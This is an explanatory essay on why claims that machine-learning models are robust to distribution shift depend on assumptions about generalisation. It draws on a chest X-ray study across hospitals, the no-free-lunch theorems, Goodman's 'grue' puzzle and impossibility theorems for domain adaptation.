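# Why robustness to distribution shift always rests on assumptions about generalisation

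## Distribution shift and what a robustness claim says

In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the source of a model's training examples and the source of the inputs it later handles. A spam filter faces this when spammers change their wording. People call a model robust if it still behaves well after such a change, but it is hard to say what could justify promising that it will.

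The usual setting is supervised learning, where each example pairs an input x, such as a chest X-ray, with the correct output y, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. The training distribution gives the probability of each pair (x, y) in the source of the examples used to fit the model. The test distribution does the same for the source of the cases on which the model is evaluated or used. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, so if a clinic sees only adults, the support of its distribution contains no X-rays of children.

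A model's error rate is the probability that it gives the wrong output on a fresh example. This probability depends on the distribution the example is drawn from, so a model has a separate error rate for each distribution. Developers can't observe an error rate directly, so they estimate it by counting mistakes on a sample. They hold this sample back from training because a model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them.

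Suppose that the held-out examples and the future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each held-out example is then like a toss of a coin whose bias is the model's true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the error rate measured on n examples differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, that probability is less than one in a thousand. The bound is the same for any model, whether it is a neural network or a lookup table.

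The bound above does require the training and test data to come from a single source. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation program that learns from United Nations documents. New UN documents are in-distribution, but requests from ordinary users are out-of-distribution because they contain colloquial phrases and differ in sentence length, so the bound no longer applies to them. In an autumn 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer states the standard assumption that the training and test distributions are equal, then adds that this is "never true in the real world".

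### An X-ray classifier at another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier, to detect pneumonia. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the disease above a random case without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together scored 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions, but 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

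Much of the explanation is that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films but only 1.2% of the NIH films. A trivial program that ignored the lungs and ranked every film by its hospital's average therefore scored 0.861 on the mixed test set. Networks can easily pick up that cue. One that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films, partly because technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture. The hospital of origin was a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the right output in training but not after the shift. It doesn't help in Indiana, where every film comes from the same hospital network. The joint model scored 0.733 on NIH films alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone, so it probably detected pneumonia from the lungs about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals, and scored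 lower there because it could no longer use the hospital as a cue.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how evenly pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 at its home hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the home score rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score did not rise and may have fallen, to 0.641.

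A model's performance does not always drop when it is used at a different hospital. The researchers found no significant drop in two of the study's five natural comparisons, but both involved the Indiana dataset, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, so they could easily have missed a modest drop. Newer results are also mixed. In *An ensemble model approach for identifying pulmonary tuberculosis on chest X-ray* (2026), every individual model was near-perfect on internal tests but did worse on an independent dataset. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preparing a network on 816,183 radiographs, and the method that performed best at medium resolution was still the best at outside institutions.

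### Shift in the inputs, the outputs and the rule between them

The probability of a pair splits into factors in two ways, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses to sort shifts by the part that changes:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

Here P(X) says how often each input occurs, P(Y) how often each output occurs, and the bar reads "given".

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, so the model sees different inputs but any particular input still has the same right answer. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. In the X-ray data, most Mount Sinai films came from portable scanners and the patients averaged 63 years old, while the Indiana films all came from outpatients,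 who averaged 50.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia becomes rarer but looks the same on an X-ray. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift and warns that its difference from covariate shift is subtle. To see why, suppose a certain lung shadow is ten times as common in films with pneumonia as in films without. At Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, a film with that shadow has an 84% chance of showing pneumonia. In Indiana, where the rate is 1.0%, the chance is 9%. A model that had learned the Mount Sinai probability perfectly would be badly wrong in Indiana, even though the disease and the imaging were the same.

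Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same, so that the same input has a different right answer. Dive into Deep Learning gives the examples of diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time, and the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States. The hospitals differed in a similar way, because the labelling software for Mount Sinai counted a film as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised the finding as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two institutions applied. In the textbook's extreme case, all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". The pictures are unchanged, so no number of new unlabelled pictures would reveal the shift.

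Zech and colleagues do not use these three terms, and their hospitals differed in all three respects, so the move to Indiana fits none of the definitions exactly. The categories are better treated as assumptions about a shift, each of which allows some things to change and requires others to stay fixed.

The usual notion of a change in P(Y | X) is also ill-defined when the training and test supports differ, as *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes. If the training source can never produce a certain input, it assigns no probabilities to the outputs for that input, so there is nothing to compare the test probabilities with. Mount Sinai's emergency department, for instance, stored its X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white. If a network had learned only from ordinary films, its training data would not determine whether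 P(Y | X) had changed for inverted ones.

### The three parts of a robustness claim

The claim "this model is robust" is incomplete. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, call robustness a "multi-place concept": one thing stays stable under changes to another, within a limited range of changes and up to some tolerance. They argue that the concept is hard to operationalise if the range is left unspecified. For distribution shift, a complete claim specifies a model, a class of shifts, and a property that the model keeps under those shifts, with the tolerance included (such as "an AUC of at least 0.8").

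A robustness claim that doesn't specify which property is preserved can hide a failure. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classifiers, describes a pneumonia model that was trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou and then tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. Its sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases it caught, held at 99.4%, but its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly cleared, fell to 59.4%. It would have been correct to claim that the model would still catch pneumonia after this shift, but not that it would still be accurate.

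The class of shifts is the part that people most often leave out, and Arjovsky builds it into the definition. He calls each possible data source an environment and writes R(e, f) for the risk of model f in environment e, which is its average loss there (the error rate, if every mistake costs one point). Out-of-distribution performance is then the worst case over a family E of environments:

worst-case risk of f = maximum of R(e, f) over all e in E

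Asking for good average performance instead requires a probability for every environment, and Arjovsky doubts that prior knowledge often comes in a form that yields one. Both approaches require someone to specify what is in E.

One of his examples shows how much depends on that choice. Let X₁ be random noise with variance 1. Let Y be X₁ plus independent noise with variance 1, and let X₂ be βY plus further independent noise with variance 1, where β differs between environments. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, and the training environments have β = 10 and β = 20. The predictor X₂/15 has a mean squared error of 2(β/15 − 1)² + 1/225, which is about 0.23 in both training environments. The predictor X₁ has an error of 1 in every environment, so it looks much worse in training. The claim "X₂/15 keeps its error below 0.25" is true for every β from 10 to 20. But at β = −200 the error is about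 411, and over all real values of β it has no upper limit, so X₁ has a far lower worst-case error in that wider class. The claim about X₂/15 is therefore true for one class of shifts and false for the other, although the model and the property are the same.

Learning theory treats deliberate attacks the same way. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) defines robust performance relative to a perturbation type, a rule specifying which altered versions of each input count. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, requires a model to behave the same on all "relevantly similar" inputs and concedes that this phrase is imprecise until someone defines it, for instance as a maximum distance between two images. A claim that a model is robust to small pixel changes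 is therefore no evidence of how it will perform at a new hospital.

### Learners and the rules they prefer

So far the claim has been about a finished model, but it can also be about the learner. The learner is the whole procedure that turns data into that model, including the architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) and the starting weights. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) writes the relation as ĥ = L(S), where L is the learner, S the training sample and ĥ the resulting model. The claim "this classifier will work in Indiana" is about one ĥ. A claim about L, such as "this training method yields classifiers that work well in new places", has to hold for samples that nobody has collected yet.

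A learner tries to find the target rule, which assigns the correct output to each input. The hypothesis class is either the set of rules the learner can output or a set assumed to contain the target rule. Usually many rules in the class fit the training data. Arjovsky discusses a thought experiment about photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. If every cow in a particular training sample stands on grass and every camel on sand, then "cow shape" and "green background" sort that sample equally well, but the learner still chooses between them. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the training data equally well. This preference starts to matter when a photograph shows a cow on a beach, because the two rules then give different answers.

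### Two limits on what data can promise

A guarantee of good behaviour after a distribution shift needs an assumption about the shift, the target rule or the way the learner generalises, because the training data don't determine the right output on new inputs. Arjovsky writes that out-of-distribution generalisation is "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". He therefore looks for assumptions that real problems approximately satisfy and that are still strong enough for some algorithm to exploit. An assumption can fail by being too strong to hold in real problems or too weak for an algorithm to use.

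When nobody knows a model's mechanism (the computation that produces its outputs), passing a test doesn't settle what the model will do under a different shift. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end of training the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over walls and dodged enemies as skilfully as before, but it ignored the coin and went to the right-hand wall. An agent that had learned to get the coin would have produced the same training record as one that had learned to go right.

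## Why training data leave behaviour on new inputs open

The CoinRun agent's training record fitted two goals, getting the coin and going right. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a simpler case of the same problem. Developers train a neural network to sort photos into cats and dogs, and it makes very few mistakes on the training distribution. By accident, the top-left pixel is red in every training photo. The network then receives a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow.

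The variable x stands for the animal (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog), and y stands for the pixel's colour (0 for red, 1 for yellow). The developers want the network to output x, but it may have learned to output x XOR y ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Photo | Output of the rule x | Output of the rule x XOR y |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | cat | cat |
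| Dog, red pixel | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | dog | cat |

If every test photo has a yellow pixel, a network that learned the XOR rule is wrong every time, even though the mix of cats and dogs has not changed.

Collecting more photos from the same source doesn't help, because a million more photos with red pixels would also fit both rules. Testing on held-out photos from that source doesn't help either. Hoeffding's bound correctly gives both rules a low error rate, but only for photos with a red pixel. Aaronson and colleagues add that the two rules are nearly equally easy to represent in a neural network. They conclude that even when the two distributions, the sample and the hypothesis class are fixed, success after the shift depends on which rule the learner favours by default.

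People know from their experience of cats and cameras, not from the training photos, that the pixel shouldn't matter. In other tasks, the rule that flips is the right one. For example, a program that reads a bright patch as dense tissue should reverse its reading on Mount Sinai's inverted X-rays. Neither the photos with red pixels nor a collection of ordinary X-rays can show whether the rule should flip.

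### Counting the rules that remain

The XOR rule is only one of many rivals to the intended rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, count all the rivals in a toy problem. A learner must predict whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty from three features, which are whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. Adding a fourth feature, such as salted or unsalted, makes 16 kinds of bowl. Suppose the features fully determine whether a bowl is tasty, and the learner has seen the correct label for 12 of the 16 kinds.

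Each of the other four kinds could be tasty or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to complete the list of labels. Each completion is a possible target rule, and all of them agree with the training data. Whatever the learner does, it ends up with one prediction for each of the four unseen kinds. Comparing those predictions with the 16 completions gives this count:

| Mistakes on the four unseen kinds | Number of completions |
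|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 |

The average is (0×1 + 1×4 + 2×6 + 3×4 + 4×1)/16 = 2 mistakes out of four.

This count is the same for every learner. Changing a prediction changes which completions fall in each row, but not how many. A learner averages two mistakes whether it extends the pattern in the 12 labels, predicts the opposite or guesses at random. Seeing a thirteenth kind of bowl would cut the number of completions to eight, but the learner would still average 1.5 mistakes on the remaining three kinds.

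Suppose the cook stops making the 12 familiar kinds and serves only the other four. This is a covariate shift. One of the 16 completions makes the model wrong about every bowl from then on, and it fits the training labels as well as the other 15 do.

### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert, a researcher now at the Santa Fe Institute, proved the general result in the 1990s. Let there be m possible inputs and two possible outputs, and let the learner see n different inputs with their correct outputs, where n is smaller than m. The off-training-set error is the model's error rate on inputs that were not in its sample. Then, for every learner,

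average off-training-set error over all target rules = 1/2

provided that the average gives every rule the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that a version of the result also holds when the input fixes only the probability of each output.

The proof works because, with equal weights, the label of each unseen input is like an independent toss of a fair coin, which earlier tosses don't help predict. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the same argument in terms of pairs, where every distribution on which a classifier does well on unseen points has an "inverse" distribution on which it does badly.

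Cross-validation is a standard way of choosing between learners. The developer trains each candidate on part of the data, counts its mistakes on the rest and picks the candidate with the fewest. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the most mistakes. The theorem implies that the two methods do equally well on unseen inputs when their results are averaged over all target rules.

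Wolpert weights all rules equally as a tool, and he denies that the theorems advocate treating them as equally likely. He isn't recommending anti-cross-validation either. His more general formula expresses a learner's performance as a match between how the learner responds to data and how probable each target rule is given that data. An argument for a learner is therefore incomplete unless it also addresses how probable the target rules are.

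A worst-case version of the theorem needs no weighting at all. LORIA's *No free lunch theorems*, a page from a French computer science laboratory, contains a short proof. Take K equally likely inputs, label each one by tossing a fair coin, and give the learner N random examples. A fresh input is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/K)^N, and on a missing input any prediction has a 1/2 chance of being wrong. The error rate, averaged over all the labellings, is therefore at least

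½ · (1 − 1/K)^N

At least one labelling must give an error rate at least as high as the average. With a million possible inputs and 1,000 examples, the formula gives an average error rate of 0.4995, so for any learner there is a fixed, noise-free rule on which it does barely better than guessing. That rule can still be learned, because a learner that always outputs it makes no mistakes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that no learner that relies on data alone is universal, because each one fails in some situation where another would succeed.

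LORIA's proof uses the same distribution for training and testing, so a held-out sample would reveal the failure. After a distribution shift, the developer also loses that check unless they have labelled examples from the new source.

### Hume, Goodman and the appeal to simplicity

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, for instance expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. Logic alone can't justify this, because we can suppose without contradiction that the sun won't rise. The past success of such expectations can't justify it either, because treating past success as a sign of future success already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

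Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems with the part of Hume's argument that concerns logic. Mathematics alone can't show that a learner will do well, because there is always a possible situation in which it does badly. Showing that nobody has any reason to trust a learner would take Hume's whole argument, including his charge of circularity, which has no counterpart in the theorems.

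Wolpert applies his theorem to science as a whole by treating experimental set-ups as the inputs and the laws of physics as the target rule. Two universes could have produced the same results in every experiment so far and still differ in experiments nobody has run yet. Scientists could not work out from their data which universe they were in.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman added a further difficulty in 1946. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues give, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally, although the two claims conflict from 2030 onwards. The date plays the same role as the pixel in the photos.

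The usual response is to prefer the simpler hypothesis, a principle known as Occam's razor. "Green" looks simpler than "grue" because its definition doesn't need a date. Goodman replied that which word looks simpler depends on the language. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would define "green" as "grue until January 1, 2030, and bleen thereafter", so to them "green" would look more complicated.

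The same reversal works for the photos. Let z be x XOR y. Then x equals z XOR y, so the intended rule needs an XOR in a system whose basic features are z and y. A learner built on those features and biased towards simple rules would pick the wrong rule. Aaronson and colleagues respond by taking certain features of the world as basic. They prove a guarantee for rules that use few of these features, under a condition on the shift. The choice of basic features is therefore part of the assumption.

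Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a related lesson from Goodman. Even if we knew that past patterns would continue, a learner would still have to decide which pattern to extend, because any data set contains many patterns that lead to conflicting predictions.

### What the argument rules out

The thesis that robustness rests on assumptions has a true reading about learners, a true reading about knowledge and a false reading about models.

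No learner has a guarantee that covers every target rule and every shift. In the oatmeal example, whatever the learner predicts, one completion agrees with all 12 training labels and contradicts all four predictions. If that completion is the target rule, a shift to those four kinds of bowl gives an error rate of 100%.

Nobody can know from data alone that a model is robust. Someone who has seen only the 12 labelled kinds has the same evidence whichever completion is correct. To conclude that the model is right about the other four, they need a reason beyond the labels to rule out 15 of the 16 completions. Labelled examples from the test distribution would help a great deal, but using them to predict later performance means assuming that later inputs come from the same source. A hospital that tests a model on its current patients still has to assume something about the films it will produce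 after buying a new scanner.

Some models are nevertheless robust. One completion matches all four predictions, and if that completion is correct, the model is right about every bowl, even if nobody could have known this in advance. A network that learned to output the animal handles yellow pixels perfectly. Its developers may have been lucky, or they may have relied on an assumption that happened to be true. The argument is about what people can justify, not how often models fail, so a model that keeps working after many shifts is not a counterexample.

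Labels settle which rule is correct only if the set of possible inputs is finite and someone has labelled every one of them without error. Only one rule then fits the labels, and a developer can store it in a lookup table or check any other model against the full list. A model that passes this check stays correct however much the frequencies of the inputs change. Wolpert's theorem excludes this case by requiring n to be smaller than m.

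The exception is narrow because it also requires the labels to stay correct. It therefore gives no protection against concept shift. Each input's description must also include everything the right output depends on. If the date matters, as it does for grue, a complete list of emeralds without dates isn't a complete list of inputs. The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^784 forms, or about 10^236, and a chest X-ray is far more detailed.

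### The objection that the world is not random

A critic could accept this counting and still deny that it matters in practice. Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every rule, and nearly all of those rules are patternless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue, following earlier critics, that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because however many bowls anyone has tasted, the next unseen kind is still fifty-fifty. It isn't very significant that all learners are equal when there is nothing to learn. They also see no good reason to accept Wolpert's weighting, or even to suppose that the universe generates learning problems with fixed probabilities.

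The theorems also depend on which problems are averaged over. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a related result about optimisation, the search for the input with the best value. For a finite set of functions, all search methods perform equally on average if and only if every function is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that reshuffling a function's values among its inputs always gives another function in the set. Problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, raises a similar objection to the argument that the theorems make general intelligence impossible, since a system needs to do well only in our universe, which has a great deal of structure.

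*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed version of the objection. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings have no such program. If every string of n bits is equally likely, the probability of drawing one whose shortest program is at least k bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−k), so fewer than one string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself.

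Real data are very different from random data. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on several tables of data and two standard image collections, then used the networks to compress the labels. Even counting the space needed to store the network, the compressed labels were far smaller than random labels would allow. They also turned tables about subjects such as online advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks designed for photographs still generalised well on these images.

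Language models showed a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formula needed to produce the sequence grew longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce repetitive sequences. The researchers conclude that the assumptions behind the no-free-lunch theorems are "completely misaligned with the real world".

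This is good evidence that equal weighting does not describe the problems people actually give to learners, and it helps explain why one architecture can do well on so many of them. But the explanation relies on the added assumption that the target rule is simple in the same sense in which the learner prefers simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues state this condition when they write that untrained networks can guess accurately "as long as the true sequence distribution also favors low complexity". Wolpert had already made this reply to an earlier argument from algorithmic complexity. In his view, that argument starts from the assumption that rules with short programs are more probable, and then shows that some learners do better under that assumption, which his theorem allows.

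Wolpert also holds that showing the real world isn't uniform doesn't by itself show which algorithm to use. He supports this with a second average, over all the ways of assigning probabilities to rules, in which every algorithm again does equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this repeats the original problem, since he now needs a reason to weight all those assignments equally. Their objection seems right, but it doesn't refute Wolpert's simpler point that anyone who recommends a learner has to say which regularity it exploits. If the evidence for that regularity is that past datasets had it, then expecting future data to have it too is the inference Hume questioned.

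For distribution shift there is a more practical difficulty, which is that "the world is simple" is too weak an assumption to choose between the rules in the photo example. Both rules are short. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound that, with probability at least 1 − δ, limits a model's true error rate R by its error rate on n training examples, R̂, and its complexity in bits, K:

R ≤ R̂ + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

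Suppose the rule x takes 1,000 bits to write down, the XOR adds 10 bits, and both rules fit 50,000 training photos perfectly. With δ = 0.01, the bound on the error rate R is about 8.4% for either rule. R is the error rate on the distribution that supplied the training photos, where every pixel is red. The claim by Goldblum and colleagues is about problems that a learner handles badly, which they distinguish from out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails.

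A learner could instead treat the 10 extra bits as decisive and always choose the shorter rule, which would get the photos right provided that z isn't basic in the programming language. But the shorter rule doesn't always work after a shift. In the X-ray study, ranking each film by its hospital's average was a much shorter rule than any description of diseased lungs, but it was useless in Indiana.

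Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose replacing the single grand assumption about the universe with many local ones. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption but that there need not be one assumption that all of them share. On this view, many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that the user chooses. The simplest such method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule in the class with the fewest training mistakes. For a class of M rules and n examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

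√(ln M / 2n)

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training mistakes, converges on the worst rule in the class. This is a clear reason to prefer the first method, and it is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because the guarantee is relative to the class. If every rule in the class is bad, the method will pick a bad rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the general point that a method can be justified relative to a model, even though no model is justified absolutely.

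Like Hoeffding's bound, the guarantee covers only a single distribution, so it doesn't extend to shifted data. The rules x and x XOR y both make no mistakes on the training photos, so if the class contains both, the method may return either without violating the bound. A guarantee for yellow pixels requires an added assumption about them, or a preference between rules that amounts to such an assumption.

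Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that local assumptions don't solve Hume's problem of induction. Each one needs a justification, which usually comes from an earlier inference with its own assumptions, and the chain of justifications leads back to Hume's problem. Local assumptions are still much easier to examine than a claim about the whole universe, such as that nature is uniform. For example, a hospital can find out whether any of its departments store their X-rays inverted.

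## What the impossibility theorems prove

A hospital that checks how its departments store X-rays relies on a narrow assumption that it can inspect. Other narrow assumptions sound just as reasonable, for instance that patients elsewhere look much the same, or that a given X-ray would get the same diagnosis anywhere. Several groups of researchers have proved that particular assumptions of this kind are too weak for any learner to guarantee good performance after a shift. Most of the proofs describe two situations that give the learner the same data but have different correct answers on the test distribution. The learner's output is therefore wrong in at least one of them.

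### Similar inputs, a shared rule and unchanged labelling

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. For example, a hospital might have diagnosed films from New York and undiagnosed films from Indiana. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its error rate on the test distribution is close to that of the best rule in a given hypothesis class. An assumption counts as sufficient only if a single learner, with sample sizes fixed in advance, succeeds on every pair of distributions that satisfies the assumption.

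They examine three assumptions:

- Similar inputs: wherever two rules in the class disagree, the two distributions put nearly the same probability on the inputs concerned.
- A shared rule: some rule in the class has a low error rate on both distributions.
- Unchanged labelling: P(Y | X) is the same in both, which is covariate shift.

Similar inputs and unchanged labelling do not together guarantee low test error. In one example, 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points. The class contains every threshold rule, which outputs 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there on. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so the two distributions differ by at most 0.1 percentage points on it. But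 the training data are consistent with the even points all being labelled 0 and with them all being labelled 1. Each prediction on an even point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the error rates for the two cases add to 100% and at least one is 50% or more.

Learning can also fail when the labelling stays the same and one rule does well on both the training and test distributions. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.97, label 0 from 0.97 to 0.99, and label 1 above that. The test inputs all lie above 0.99, in the gaps between training inputs. If their labels are all 1, the rule "always 1" is perfect on them and wrong on only 2% of the training distribution. If their labels are all 0, the rule "1 up to 0.97, 0 above" is perfect on them and wrong on only 1% of the training distribution. In both cases some rule does well on both distributions,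 but the learner can't tell which rule it is.

The remaining two assumptions, similar inputs and a shared rule, are together sufficient, as earlier work had shown. Unchanged labelling can't replace either of them and isn't needed when both hold, so Ben-David and colleagues call it "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. This is awkward for the field because covariate shift, its most popular assumption, is that labelling stays unchanged while the inputs change.

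These examples test on inputs that never occur in training, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving those inputs a very small probability in training would not change the outcome. The learner has to fix its sample size before it knows the distributions, so the probability can always be small enough for the sample to miss those inputs.

The second construction also shows that a common remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs, can fail. Without re-weighting, a learner that minimises training mistakes picks the cut-off at 0.97 and predicts 0 for every test input. With re-weighting, it fits the training examples above 0.99, which are all labelled 1, and predicts 1 for every test input. Re-weighting therefore makes every prediction right if the test labels are 1 and every prediction wrong if they are 0, and the learner's data are the same in both cases.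 A few labelled examples from the test distribution would show which case holds, but the theorems apply only to learners that have none.

### How much data stronger assumptions require

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) makes much stronger assumptions: the labelling doesn't change, the two distributions are closely related, and a small hypothesis class contains a rule that makes no mistakes on the test distribution. Even so, the total number of labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs that a learner needs grows without limit as the input space gets larger.

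In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of possible inputs. It depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination.

A remark by Ben-David and colleagues helps explain the difference. The assumption of unchanged labelling relates the two samples only where the same input occurs in both, which rarely happens in a large input space. If a learner draws 500 inputs from each of two sources, and both sources range evenly over the same million inputs, the expected number of matching pairs is 500 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.25, and about 78% of the time there is no match. With ten billion possible inputs, the learner would need 50,000 from each source to have the same chance of a match.

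The result is less restrictive than the 2010 theorems, because enough data can solve the problem. Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings most of the data can be unlabelled test inputs, and the learner needs only the usual number of labelled training examples. For a hospital, undiagnosed films are far cheaper than diagnosed ones. Some test inputs may still be necessary, though. *Domain adaptation* (2012) proves that any learner that must choose its output from a class fixed in advance needs data from the test distribution, even under assumptions that otherwise let training data replace it.

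### Training on several environments

A learner that sees several environments might do better, because it can observe which relations hold in all of them. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that receives labelled examples from each training environment and is scored by its error rate in the worst environment that could arise.

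An unrestricted environment could contradict every prediction, as in the oatmeal example, so Ahuja and colleagues assume that every environment shares one linear boundary. Let z be the invariant features, whose relation to the right output is the same everywhere, such as an animal's shape. The output is

Y = 1 if w · z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

except that noise flips it with a fixed probability q, which is below 1/2. The learner sees a linear mixture of z and some spurious features, such as the background, from which both could in principle be recovered. The distributions of both kinds of feature can change arbitrarily between environments. A model that uses the true boundary has an error rate of q in all of them.

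The theorem applies when the invariant features seen in training stay within a bounded region and leave a gap on each side of the boundary. Any deterministic algorithm then produces a model whose error rate exceeds q in some permitted environment, because more than one boundary fits in the gap. Suppose there are two invariant features. In training, the first lies between 1 and 2 for one class and between −2 and −1 for the other, while the second always lies between −1 and 1. The rule "first feature ≥ 0" separates the classes, and so does "first feature ≥ half the second feature". The two rules agree on every training input but disagree at the point (1, 4), so a model that learned the wrong rule will misclassify inputs in an environment concentrated there.

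Linear regression, where the output is a number, doesn't have this problem. Given enough sufficiently varied environments, a method that looks for relations common to all of them is guaranteed to generalise even when the invariant features move outside their training range. This is possible because numbers measured in a small region can determine the slope of a line, whereas class labels show only which side of the boundary a point is on.

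The impossibility also disappears if future environments keep their invariant features within the region that the training environments covered, because boundaries that agree on that region then give the same answers. Ordinary training can still fail when a spurious feature takes values outside its training range. In an example that Ahuja and colleagues adapt from earlier work, feature a is 0 or 1 and equals the correct output, while feature b is 0 or 1 and usually matches a. A model that outputs 1 when 2a + b ≥ 1.5 is right for all four combinations. If b becomes 10, the model outputs 1 whatever a is. Even infinitely many training environments don't help if b is 0 or 1 in all of them.

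Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, make a friendlier assumption about what comes next. Environments are random draws from a fixed distribution over environments, all of them contain the same inputs, and the score is an average over environments instead of the worst case. The learner sees E environments, with unlimited labelled data from each. Suppose the hypothesis class can label m inputs in every possible way, and E is at least the class's VC dimension. Then, for any learner, some distribution over environments makes its expected error rate exceed that of the best possible rule by at least

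c · min( (m − 1)/(E·h), √((m − 1)/E) )

Here c is a fixed constant, and h measures how far the environments are from an even split on an input's label. If the input has label 1 in 55% of environments, h is 0.1.

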